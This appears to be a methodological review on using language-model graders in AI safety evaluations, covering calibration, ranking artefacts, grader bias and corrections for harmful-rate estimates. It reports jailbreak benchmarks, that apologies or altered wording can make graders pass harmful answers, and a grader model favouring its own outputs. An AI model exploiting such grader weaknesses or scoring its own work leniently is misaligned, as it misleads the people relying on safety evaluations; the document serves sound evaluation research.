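Human labels are expensive, but choosing a correction with labels from an automatic grader instead can lead to a poor choice, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows. Two language models answered factual questions and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers fitted corrections to this confidence and chose between the corrections using exact match, a program that accepts an answer only if it matches a reference answer.

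On 141 test answers labelled by exact match, the chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 lower (better) than raw confidence. When people labelled the same answers, the rules' score was 0.103 higher (worse), with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.166. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the rules rejected 57 more correct answers per 100 than raw confidence did, but only 8 more wrong ones.

Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all its errors favoured whichever rule was less confident. Take a correct answer to which raw confidence gives 1.00 and an isotonic correction gives 0.72. Under the right label, the squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so raw confidence wins. If exact match calls the answer wrong, they become 1 and 0.52, and the correction wins. In general, a label error shifts the comparison between two rules by

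−2 (p_a − p_b)(s − y)

where p_a and p_b are the rules' probabilities, s is the label used and y is the true one. Here that is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, a large shift towards the correction. Errors on answers where the rules agree have no effect, so a grader's average accuracy doesn't show whether it will choose badly.

The study by Feng and colleagues is a pilot, and exact match is much cruder than a language-model grader. On fresh questions, the chosen rule was only 0.017 worse than raw confidence under human labels, and the interval included zero. Under labels from language-model graders given only the reference answers, the best rule matched the one under human labels on the pooled pilot answers, but on the fresh answers it was a corrected rule. On a third set, Platt scaling did slightly better under human labels. The study therefore shows that one-sided errors in the labels can make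 a harmful correction look like an improvement, but not that raw confidence is generally better.

Such errors are plausible in safety evaluations. If the grader that supplies the labels passes dangerous instructions whenever they appear in fiction, the evaluator will favour a correction that lowers the poisoner story's score.

### When the labelled sample differs from the evaluation

A correction can also fail when the share of harmful answers in the evaluation differs from that in the labelled sample. Suppose 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones get a certain score. In a labelled sample that is half harmful, 90% of the answers with this score are harmful. If only 5% of the answers in the evaluation are harmful, the figure drops to 32%, although the grader scores each kind of answer as before. A correction fitted to a balanced benchmark, such as Hu's, will therefore tend to exaggerate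 harm in a target model that refuses most requests.

The relationship between the grader's scores and harm can also change, and comparing overall harm rates will not always reveal it. Suppose a correction gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being harmful and the other half a 75% chance, and both figures are right in the labelled sample. In a new sample, the true rates for the two halves might be reversed. Half of the answers are harmful in both samples, but every probability in the new sample is wrong by 50 percentage points. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method using only old labels and new unlabelled answers can guarantee calibration on the new answers.

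They also tested how well corrections carry over between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension, using thirteen graders and 1,176 transfers. Platt scaling fitted to one task did more harm than good in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 labels from the new task did so in only 9%. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks poorly predicted harm, with a correlation of 0.25 and an interval that included zero. Most of the graders were small, each test had only 24 items, and the labels came mostly from fixed rules, so the percentages may differ for safety grading.

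Calibrating a grader on easy cases and then using it on hard ones is especially risky. *SCOPE* (2026) chose confidence thresholds meant to keep a grader's error rate on accepted comparisons at or below 10%. Thresholds set on an easier benchmark led to error rates of up to 20% on harder ones. Thresholds set on harder benchmarks were too cautious on easier ones, with error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%. An evaluator who labels only flat refusals and complete recipes for calibration should expect the grader to exceed its target error rate on short stories that partly describe a preparation.

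The labelled answers may also come from a different model than the one being evaluated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that reusing one set of labels across models can distort results even when the grader's calibration differs only moderately between them, and that comparisons between models are distorted more than estimates for a single model. If one model writes its dangerous answers as plain instructions and another hides them in dialogue, a raw score of 5 may correspond to a human score of 5 for the first model and 8 for the second. A shared calibration curve would give both the same corrected score. An evaluator comparing models should therefore label some answers from each and check whether one curve fits them all.

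## Rankings of models and what distorts them

To rank models, an evaluator has to reduce each model's grades to one number. How she does this can change the order of the models, and so can her choice of grader or the style of the answers. A difference in rank that comes from the scoring procedure rather than the models is a ranking artefact.

### From grades to a ranking

The simplest way to rank models is to average each model's scores, but this can distort the ranking when tasks have different scales. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, give an example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. The scores on the third task are 10, 13 and 15, and all other scores are 5 or lower. System A ranks first because it has the lowest total, but it would rank last without the third task.

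Evaluators can stop one task from dominating by rescaling each task or dimension to the same range before averaging.

Win rates avoid scales altogether. The evaluator compares two models' answers to the same prompt and counts how often each wins. To rank many models, she can average each model's win rate over all its opponents, or fit a Bradley-Terry model. This gives each model a positive strength s and assumes

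P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A model with a strength of 3 should therefore beat a model with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons.

### How adding a model can reverse the order of two others

Min-max rescaling breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the order of two models should not depend on a third. If A ranks as safer than B, testing another model can put B ahead.

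Suppose models A, B and C have the scores below on two safety dimensions, where higher is safer. An evaluator rescales each dimension so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, and averages the two. She then adds model D and repeats the calculation.

| | Refusing dangerous requests | Protecting personal data | Average without D | Average with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
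| B | 80 | 58 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0.38 |
| D | 10 | 50 | | 0.28 |

Adding D puts B ahead of A, although neither model's raw scores have changed. A leads B by 10 points on refusals, and B leads A by 8 points on personal data. Without D, the refusal scores span 20 points and the personal data scores span 18, so the normalised leads are 0.50 and 0.44. D widens the refusal range to 80 points, which cuts A's normalised lead to 0.125.

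D would reverse the order even with a much higher refusal score, as long as that score was below 67.5 and its personal data score stayed the same. A developer whose model had come second to A could therefore win by also submitting a weak model.

Z-scores can also reverse the order of two models when another model is added, as the translation rankings at WMT showed. With z-scores, A leads B by 0.66 to 0.59 without D, but B leads A by 0.95 to 0.48 with D included. The raw averages are 70 for A and 69 for B whether or not the evaluator tests D. Fixed-reference scaling also keeps A and B in the same order when D is added, as long as the references stay the same.

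Current benchmarks still use min-max rescaling. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten models on four data-science competitions with three time limits, and rescaled the results within each combination of competition and time limit. A model's final score is the average of its best rescaled result in each competition. Pinchuk notes that these scores are relative because they depend on the range of results. In one competition, with the longest time limit, the best model scored 0.928 and another scored 0.813, so the range was at least 0.115. A difference of 0.01 between two models therefore became a difference of less than 0.09 after rescaling. If the weakest models had not taken part, the same difference would have been larger after rescaling. *TML-bench* has no language-model grader, but the arithmetic is the same for harm scores.

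A model that leads on every dimension scores 1.0 on each, and adding a weak model can't change that. But it can reverse the ranking of models with different strengths, such as A and B.

### Ranks and votes

Much of the criticism of benchmark averages comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Colombo and colleagues treat tasks as voters and systems as candidates. They recommend the Borda count, which ranks the systems on each task and adds up the ranks, so the scale of each task's scores doesn't matter. In their six-task example, this puts system C first and system A last.

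Colombo and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 systems and 20 tasks. Reversing the systems' true order on two to five tasks was enough to badly distort a ranking by average score. The most robust version of the Borda count reached the same error only when 10 or 11 tasks were reversed. However, the reversed tasks spread the systems at least as far apart as the other tasks did, which could give the reversed tasks extra weight in the average.

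The Borda count does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives either. In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) started with two random systems from a language benchmark, added others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. On GLUE, which had 30 systems, this happened an average of 8.0 times with the Borda count and never with the plain average. It happened an average of 2.8 times with the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a system beats on a majority of tasks and subtracts the number that beat it.

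No method based only on ranks can avoid the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, any rule that can combine every possible set of rankings and respects unanimous preferences must either violate independence of irrelevant alternatives or always follow one voter. For a benchmark, following one voter would mean ranking the models by a single task. Arrow's result does not apply to plain averages because they use the sizes of the scores, but the scores must be on comparable scales.

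Rankings by win rate can also reverse when another model is added. Suppose A beats B on 55% of prompts, A beats C on 60%, and B beats C on 90%. If the evaluator tests only A and B, A comes first. If C is included, B comes first, with an average win rate of 67.5% against A's 57.5%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would also put B first, because it then ranks models by their total wins.

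An evaluator can check for reversals by removing each model in turn and recalculating the ranking. If models A and B change places when she removes C, she should report that their order depends on which other models she tested.

### Changing the grader

Graders can agree on the order of models and still disagree about how good they are. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, had nine models carry out 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI platform. Three graders scored each of the 1,602 results from 0 to 10, where 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. The graders ranked the nine models almost identically. Their Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are the same and 0 when they show no overall agreement, was 0.955. The levels of their scores were up to a point apart:

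| Grader | Mean for all models | Mean for GPT-5.6-sol | Mean for Claude Opus 5 | Models with a mean of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.37 | 7.90 | 6.40 | 0 |
| Grok-4.5 | 6.24 | 8.01 | 8.15 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 6.38 | 8.20 | 8.29 | 2 |

Two graders scored two models above the threshold, and one grader scored none above it. No human scored the work, so the study can't show which graders were right.

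First place also depends on the grader, even though W is high. GPT-5.6-sol, one of the models under test, is the only grader that ranks itself first. Averaging all three graders' scores puts it 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, but averaging only Grok's and Qwen's puts Claude ahead by about 0.1 points.

Brueckner and colleagues estimate how much a grader favours its own work:

self-preference = (its score for itself − its score for others) − (peers' score for it − peers' score for others)

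The subtraction removes the effects of the grader's overall severity and of the quality of its own work, as rated by its peers. The result was 0.83 points for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.11 for Grok.

Comparing answers in pairs does not remove self-preference. GPT-5.6-sol beat Claude in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and the intervals for their Bradley-Terry strengths did not overlap. But GPT-5.6-sol judged some of those comparisons itself, and the intervals reflect only uncertainty from sampling tasks, so adding tasks would narrow them without removing the bias.

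If graders differ only by a constant, evaluators can correct for it. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, had five graders score answers to 820 reasoning problems from 53 combinations of model and settings. They fitted a relative of the many-facet Rasch model:

y = a(θ − b) + γ + noise

Here y is the log-odds of the score, θ is the target model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones, and γ is the grader's leniency. Leniency ranged from −0.54 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash, a gap of 1.10 logits (units of log-odds), or about a third of the range of ability among the target models.

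The correction subtracts γ from y before estimating ability. Without it, using Gemini 3 Flash as the only grader raises estimated ability by an average of 0.36, and using Claude 4.5 Haiku as the only grader lowers it by 0.35. Shifts of this size can reverse the ranking of two models even when their abilities differ widely. At their high thinking settings, GPT 5 has an ability of 0.58 and Claude 4.6 Opus has 1.06. If Gemini graded GPT 5 and Haiku graded Opus, the uncorrected estimates would be about 0.93 for GPT 5 and 0.71 for Opus.

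With the correction, each of the five graders' estimates for the models differed from the joint estimates by an average of 0.10 to 0.16 logits, and no grader placed a model more than three ranks from its joint position. Neighbouring models are often closer together than that, so the correction doesn't settle their order. Patel and colleagues also warn that it works only for the five graders in the study. To estimate a new grader's leniency, they would first need it to score the same answers.

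One correction per grader is not enough if the grader is more lenient towards some models than others. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of overconfident medical answers, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 graded 3,534 answers. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,147 answers unsafe that Claude labelled safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe rate was 54 percentage points higher than Claude's for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 4.7 points higher for answers from Grok 4.3. If, for example, Claude's unsafe rates were 20% for Gemini and 40% for Grok, GPT-5.4-nano's would be 74% and about 45%, and the two graders would disagree about which model was safer.

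Graders do not always differ this much. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o agreed on 95.2% of 250 verdicts about unsafe compliance and flagged nearly the same number of answers. When graders differ, a more precise policy in the prompt may not make them agree. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety graders and found that they mostly relied on their own boundary between safe and unsafe, even when the prompt specified another.

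### Apologies and other surface features

Graders may also treat models unequally because of how the models write. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 graders on 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse material. Three people compared the answers in each pair. The researchers then made changes that should not affect safety, such as adding an apology to the start of an answer or swapping the order of the two answers.

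In one test, graders compared an answer with a copy that began with an apology for being unable to respond. The rest of the copy was identical, so the correct verdict was a tie. A more realistic test used pairs of answers from different models, added the apology to all of one model's answers, and measured the change in that model's win rate. These are the results for six of the graders, in percentage points:

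| Grader | Net preference for the copy with an apology | Change in win rate from an apology | Effect of position on win rate (positive favours the first answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, a shift of 15 points would turn a 45% to 55% loss into a 60% to 40% win. A model that apologises before giving dangerous instructions could therefore rank as safer than one that gives the same instructions without apologising.

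Position had even larger effects, but evaluators can largely cancel them by grading each pair in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't remove the effect of apologies, because they are part of a model's style. Other surface features had smaller effects in the realistic test. A fake source lowered win rates by up to 8 points, while wordier phrasing or a closing offer of help changed them by no more than 2.

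Checking graders against people would not have revealed these problems. The graders agreed with the human majority on 62-71% of pairs, but those that agreed more often were not necessarily less affected by surface features. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined three graders, two of which had opposing position biases. This panel was much less sensitive than most single graders, but apologies and position still affected it. They chose the three graders after seeing how each performed on the same answers, so the panel might do less well on new ones.

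The graders in *Safer or Luckier?* date from 2023 and 2024. A newer study, *Style Over Substance* (2026), also changed how answers sounded without changing their content. Putting a refusal before harmful content flipped 19.9% of verdicts. The figure fell to 1.7% when the prompt told the grader to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to judge only usable harmful content. Graders may therefore follow instructions to ignore tone better than instructions to move their boundary between safe and unsafe.

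*Style Over Substance* also found that the safest model was Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, depending on the grader. For six of the seven language-model graders, the safest model stayed the same in only 39-85% of random resamples of the data. Those graders had labelled 93-100% of each model's answers unsafe, so there was little difference between the models to measure.

### When the order survives

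There is good evidence that model rankings can stay the same even when absolute scores change. In *GIM*, rankings from separate graders had an average Spearman correlation of 0.996, and the eight models in Kim and colleagues' study kept their order on every scoring scale.

A grader's ranking of two models is reliable when the gap between them is larger than the noise plus any difference in the grader's severity towards them. This is most likely when the gap is wide and the same grader scored both models on the same items. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6-sol scored Claude about 1.8 points lower than the other graders did, but scored itself only 0.2 points lower. That difference of 1.6 points is easily enough to determine which of two models ranks higher when the other graders put them about 0.1 points apart. It would not move Claude below Gemma-4, whose average was more than 3 points lower.

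Even a grader that treats all models alike can get their order wrong. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, studied when a grader's scores reveal the true order without reference labels. Yes/no verdicts are enough to recover the order if the grader's error rates are the same for every model and it flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones. With three or more score levels, the order may be impossible to determine without further assumptions, however many answers the grader scores.

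Suppose harm has three levels. The grader is always right about answers that deserve a 1 or a 3, but gives a 3 to 60% of those that deserve a 2:

| | True levels | True mean | Grader's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | All 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Model B | 40% are 1, 60% are 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

B has the higher true mean, but the grader gives A the higher score. A threshold of 3 doesn't restore the correct order, because the grader scores 60% of each model's answers as 3, although none of A's answers deserve that score. Vossler and colleagues note that the order can still be clear if the models' score distributions are extremely different.

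### Why a safety decision often needs the level

A company choosing the safest of several models may need only their ranking. But many safety decisions compare a model with a limit, and a ranking doesn't show whether a model is within it. Harmful rates of 1%, 2% and 4% give the same ranking as rates of 20%, 40% and 80%. If a developer has promised not to release any model that gives harmful answers to more than 5% of a set of attacks, the promise rules out all three models in the second group, including the safest.

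Developers also need more than the ranking when they decide whether a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In the medical study, a prompt intended to reduce overconfidence lowered the unsafe rate on the same 1,200 pairs of answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano graded them and by 13.1 when Claude did. A constant difference in severity would have cancelled out in this before-and-after comparison, so the graders must have differed in some other way too. If the prompt also makes a model less helpful, the developer needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

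A model can also keep its rank from one year to the next while its rate of harmful answers doubles, if its competitors get worse too. To find out whether that rate is still below the limit, the evaluator needs reference labels that show how often the grader passes harmful answers and flags harmless ones.

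## From verdicts to rates

A grader misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. The harmful rate is the share of answers flagged, so the misses lower it and the false flags raise it. These errors cancel only if they happen to be equal in number.

### The threshold sets the mix of errors

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of truly harmless answers that it passes, with the reference labels deciding what is true. If the grader scores from 1 to 10, both depend on the threshold. Suppose people would call 82 of a target model's 1,000 answers harmful (8.2%). The grader might do this at three thresholds:

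| Harmful if the score is at least | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 80 | 138 | 22% |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 74 | 46 | 12% |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 49 | 9 | 6% |

The target model and its answers are the same in every row. The reported rate is too high at the first two thresholds because harmless answers are so common that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. The threshold of 7 produces 120 flags, of which 46 are false.

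### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true rate. Flags come from two places, harmful answers caught and harmless answers flagged by mistake:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

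and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model graders. With an apparent rate of 12%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. The correction changes only the rate and does not show which 46 flags were wrong. Correcting single scores requires the calibration methods described earlier.

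The second equation also shows when the raw rate is too high or too low. With this grader, a perfectly safe model would still get a raw rate of 5%, and each percentage point of harmful answers adds only 0.85 points. The raw rate is therefore too high when less than a third of the answers are harmful, and too low when more than a third are. In general, the raw rate equals the true rate when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

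The formula can return a negative rate, as it would here for an apparent rate of 3%, which gives −2.4%. A slightly negative result can be due to sampling noise when the true rate is near zero, but a strongly negative one means that the error rates do not apply to these answers.

### How certain the corrected rate is

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

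[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where p is the apparent rate among n graded answers, θ is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful answers. With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 13.5%. Small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend move it to 1.5% to 12.8%. An evaluator who ignored grader error would report an interval of 10% to 14%, which is much narrower and does not contain the true rate.

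Nearly four-fifths of the variance in this example comes from uncertainty about specificity, so labels on harmless answers reduce it more. With 178 harmless and 22 harmful answers instead of 100 of each, the margin falls from 5.2 points to 4.4. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the early estimates to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. But the evaluator can't choose answers by the grader's verdict unless she corrects for that choice. If she labelled only flagged answers, every harmless answer in her sample would be a false flag, and she would measure a specificity of zero.

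### When the denominator is small

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. Because the numerator is divided by J, a small J magnifies any error in it. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, J is 0.10. An evaluator who measures the specificity on 100 harmless answers can easily be off by 5 points. If the true rate is 8.2%, the corrected rate is 39% when she measures a specificity of 0.55 and −84% when she measures 0.45. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites work from epidemiology showing that the corrected rate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one, and recommends checking J before trusting any correction.

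The formula gives no estimate when J = 0. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent that their company had deployed. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate's sensitivity to those defects was 0, and if its specificity was 1, the correction becomes 0 / 0. The grader did note a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use the grader's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. This is a small study of one product, but it suggests an easy check for an evaluator who sees a rate of 0%, which is to give the software a plainly harmful answer and see whether the verdict changes.

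### Prediction-powered inference

A rival method skips sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses labelled answers to measure how far the grader's rate is from the human rate, and subtracts the difference:

true rate ≈ grader's rate on unlabelled answers − (grader's rate − human rate on labelled answers)

Suppose people also label 200 random answers from the same target model and find 16 harmful (8%), while the grader flags 23 (11.5%). Subtracting the 3.5-point difference from the grader's 12% on the unlabelled answers gives 8.5%. If the grader flagged 14 of the 16 harmful answers, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives almost the same result, 8.6%.

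A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much weight the grader deserves:

true rate ≈ human rate on labelled answers + λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled answers − grader's rate on labelled answers)

If λ is 1 this is ordinary PPI, and if λ is 0 it ignores the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that for yes/no verdicts PPI++ with the best λ does as well as any method can under their assumptions. Their formulas give these margins for the running numbers (1,000 unlabelled answers, 200 labelled ones, a true rate of 8.2%):

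| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.4 |
| PPI | ±3.8 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.51) | ±2.9 |

Although this grader is fairly good, the evaluator would do better to discard its verdicts than to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to them. With PPI++, the 1,000 verdicts help about as much as 150 extra human labels would. Lee and colleagues also find that their corrected rate improves on human labels alone only for some combinations of true rate, sensitivity and specificity.

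Their case for the Rogan-Gladen correction assumes instead that the labelled answers are not a random sample of those under evaluation. Suppose the 200 labels come from a benchmark that is half harmful. The grader flags 47.5% of it, 2.5 points below the human rate, so PPI raises the 12% to 14.5%. PPI++ does even worse, giving about 25%, because it pulls the estimate towards the human rate in the benchmark. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 8.2%, since sensitivity and specificity do not change with the share of harmful answers.

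Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled answers are a random sample, while Lee and colleagues allow for a distribution shift, so their results do not contradict each other. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the target model's answers should use PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen correction is attractive if she cannot, or if she wants to label once and reuse the results for every new model. It assumes that the grader catches the same share of harmful answers, and passes the same share of harmless ones, whichever model wrote them.

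### Do error rates carry over between target models?

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this assumption on questions with right and wrong answers. In biology, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the worst case, applying the grader's error rates on one model's answers to both models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw comparison.

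A small difference in the grader's specificity between two models can reverse their safety ranking. Suppose model A gives harmful answers 10% of the time and model B 8%, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B. The raw rates are 13.5% for A and 16.4% for B, so B looks worse. If the evaluator corrects both with A's error rates, A drops to its true 10% but B only drops to 13.4%. The correction widens the false gap from 2.9 to 3.4 percentage points because it divides the gap by J, which is 0.85 here.

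Attack success rates from different graders can show, without any human labels, that error rates do not carry over. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, built a benchmark of 10,389 scripted multi-turn jailbreaks. Two models trained for safety grading gave these attack success rates with one attempt per conversation:

| Target model | Qwen3Guard | GPT-OSS-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 42.9% |
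| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.7% | 58.6% |

The graders' rates differ by about 30 points on the first two models, and Qwen3-8B ranks as the least safe model under one grader and the safest under the other. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same for every target model, its rate would increase linearly with the true rate (as long as J is positive). Two such graders could give different rates but would have to rank the models in the same order. These two graders rank them differently, and the reversals are too large to be sampling noise, so the sensitivity or specificity of at least one grader must vary between target models.

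Song and colleagues also had people label a sample of answers and compared two other graders with those labels. The figures below are calculated from the agreement, kappa and false positive rates they report. A sample of 149 answers per target model is consistent with all the reported values.

| Target model | Harmless answers in the sample | Llama Guard: sensitivity, specificity | GPT grader: sensitivity, specificity |
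|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 15 | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.04, 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 0.81, 0.44 | 0.09, 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 | 0.76, 0.82 | 0.89, 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11 | 0.78, 1.00 | 0.92, 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.26, 0.98 |

The GPT grader's sensitivity ranges from 0.04 to 0.92, but these figures are uncertain because the grader or the sample probably differed from those in the main results. It flagged about 3% of DeepSeek's answers in this sample, whereas a GPT grader flagged 27% in the main results. Llama Guard's sample rates are closer to its main results. Its specificities rest on few harmless answers, but it wrongly flagged 9 of 15 for DeepSeek and only 1 of 41 for Llama 3.1, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

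Whether this ruins a correction depends on which model's error rates are used to correct the other's rate. Correcting DeepSeek's rate with Llama 3.1's error rates gives 87%, close to the 90% that people found. The wrong specificity has little effect here because so few of DeepSeek's answers were harmless. Correcting Llama 3.1's rate with DeepSeek's error rates gives 30%, far below the 72% that people found.

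A grader's error rates depend on the attack as well as the target model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety graders with 6,642 human labels. On samples that were half harmful, a grader from the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's. The pattern across models was different for other attacks. These low accuracies make the graders look worse than they are, because people labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged, so that grader had misjudged every harmless answer in the samples. The variation is still evidence that a single pair of error rates can't cover every attack and target model.

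An evaluator should therefore assume that error rates do not carry over between target models until she has labelled some answers from each. Having to label those answers removes much of the Rogan-Gladen correction's cost advantage over PPI++.

### Correcting with precision

Papers on jailbreaks often check a grader by its precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and its recall, another name for sensitivity. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 answers from HarmBench, each labelled by three people. The last three columns of this table follow from the reported figures, which imply that people found 270 answers (45%) harmful:

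| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers flagged | Flagged × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.84 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.87 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.99 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.99 | 3% | 3% |

The attack success rate for the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. The grader with the highest precision misses more than four-fifths of the harmful answers. Gao used small open models for the last three graders and did not tune their prompts, so better graders may miss much less. Gao also found that people can alter a harmful answer so that a grader passes it even though it is still harmful. Error rates measured on ordinary answers do not account for this.

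Gao recommends multiplying the attack success rate by precision. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, whose corrected rate is 44%. The correction removes false flags but does not add back missed harm, so it barely changes the rates from the two Qwen graders. Dividing by sensitivity as well would bring the rates from all four graders to 45%.

Precision also transfers poorly to a new set of answers, because it depends on how common harm is. If only 5% of answers were harmful, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 20% of them, with a precision of 24%. An evaluator who multiplied the flagged rate by the old precision of 0.835 would report 17% harmful rather than 5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the right rate if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

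*A Coin Flip for Safety* also uses the precision correction. One attack it studies sends a target model up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any of the answers. In the example the paper highlights, this attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Each extra attempt gives the grader another chance to flag a harmless answer by mistake. With a specificity of 0.95 and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag among ten harmless answers is 40%. A correction for single verdicts therefore does not fit a success rate that counts a prompt as soon as any answer is flagged, and the evaluator needs to use labels to check whether the prompts counted as successes really led to harm.

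### MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from a grader with large, known errors. MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards. Each system received the requests first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that Maple and colleagues call the Resilience Gap.

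The grader is an ensemble of language models that works in stages. It checks for a refusal, decodes the answer if necessary, and then gives two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer violating. An answer that scores 1 on both scales counts the same as a flat refusal.

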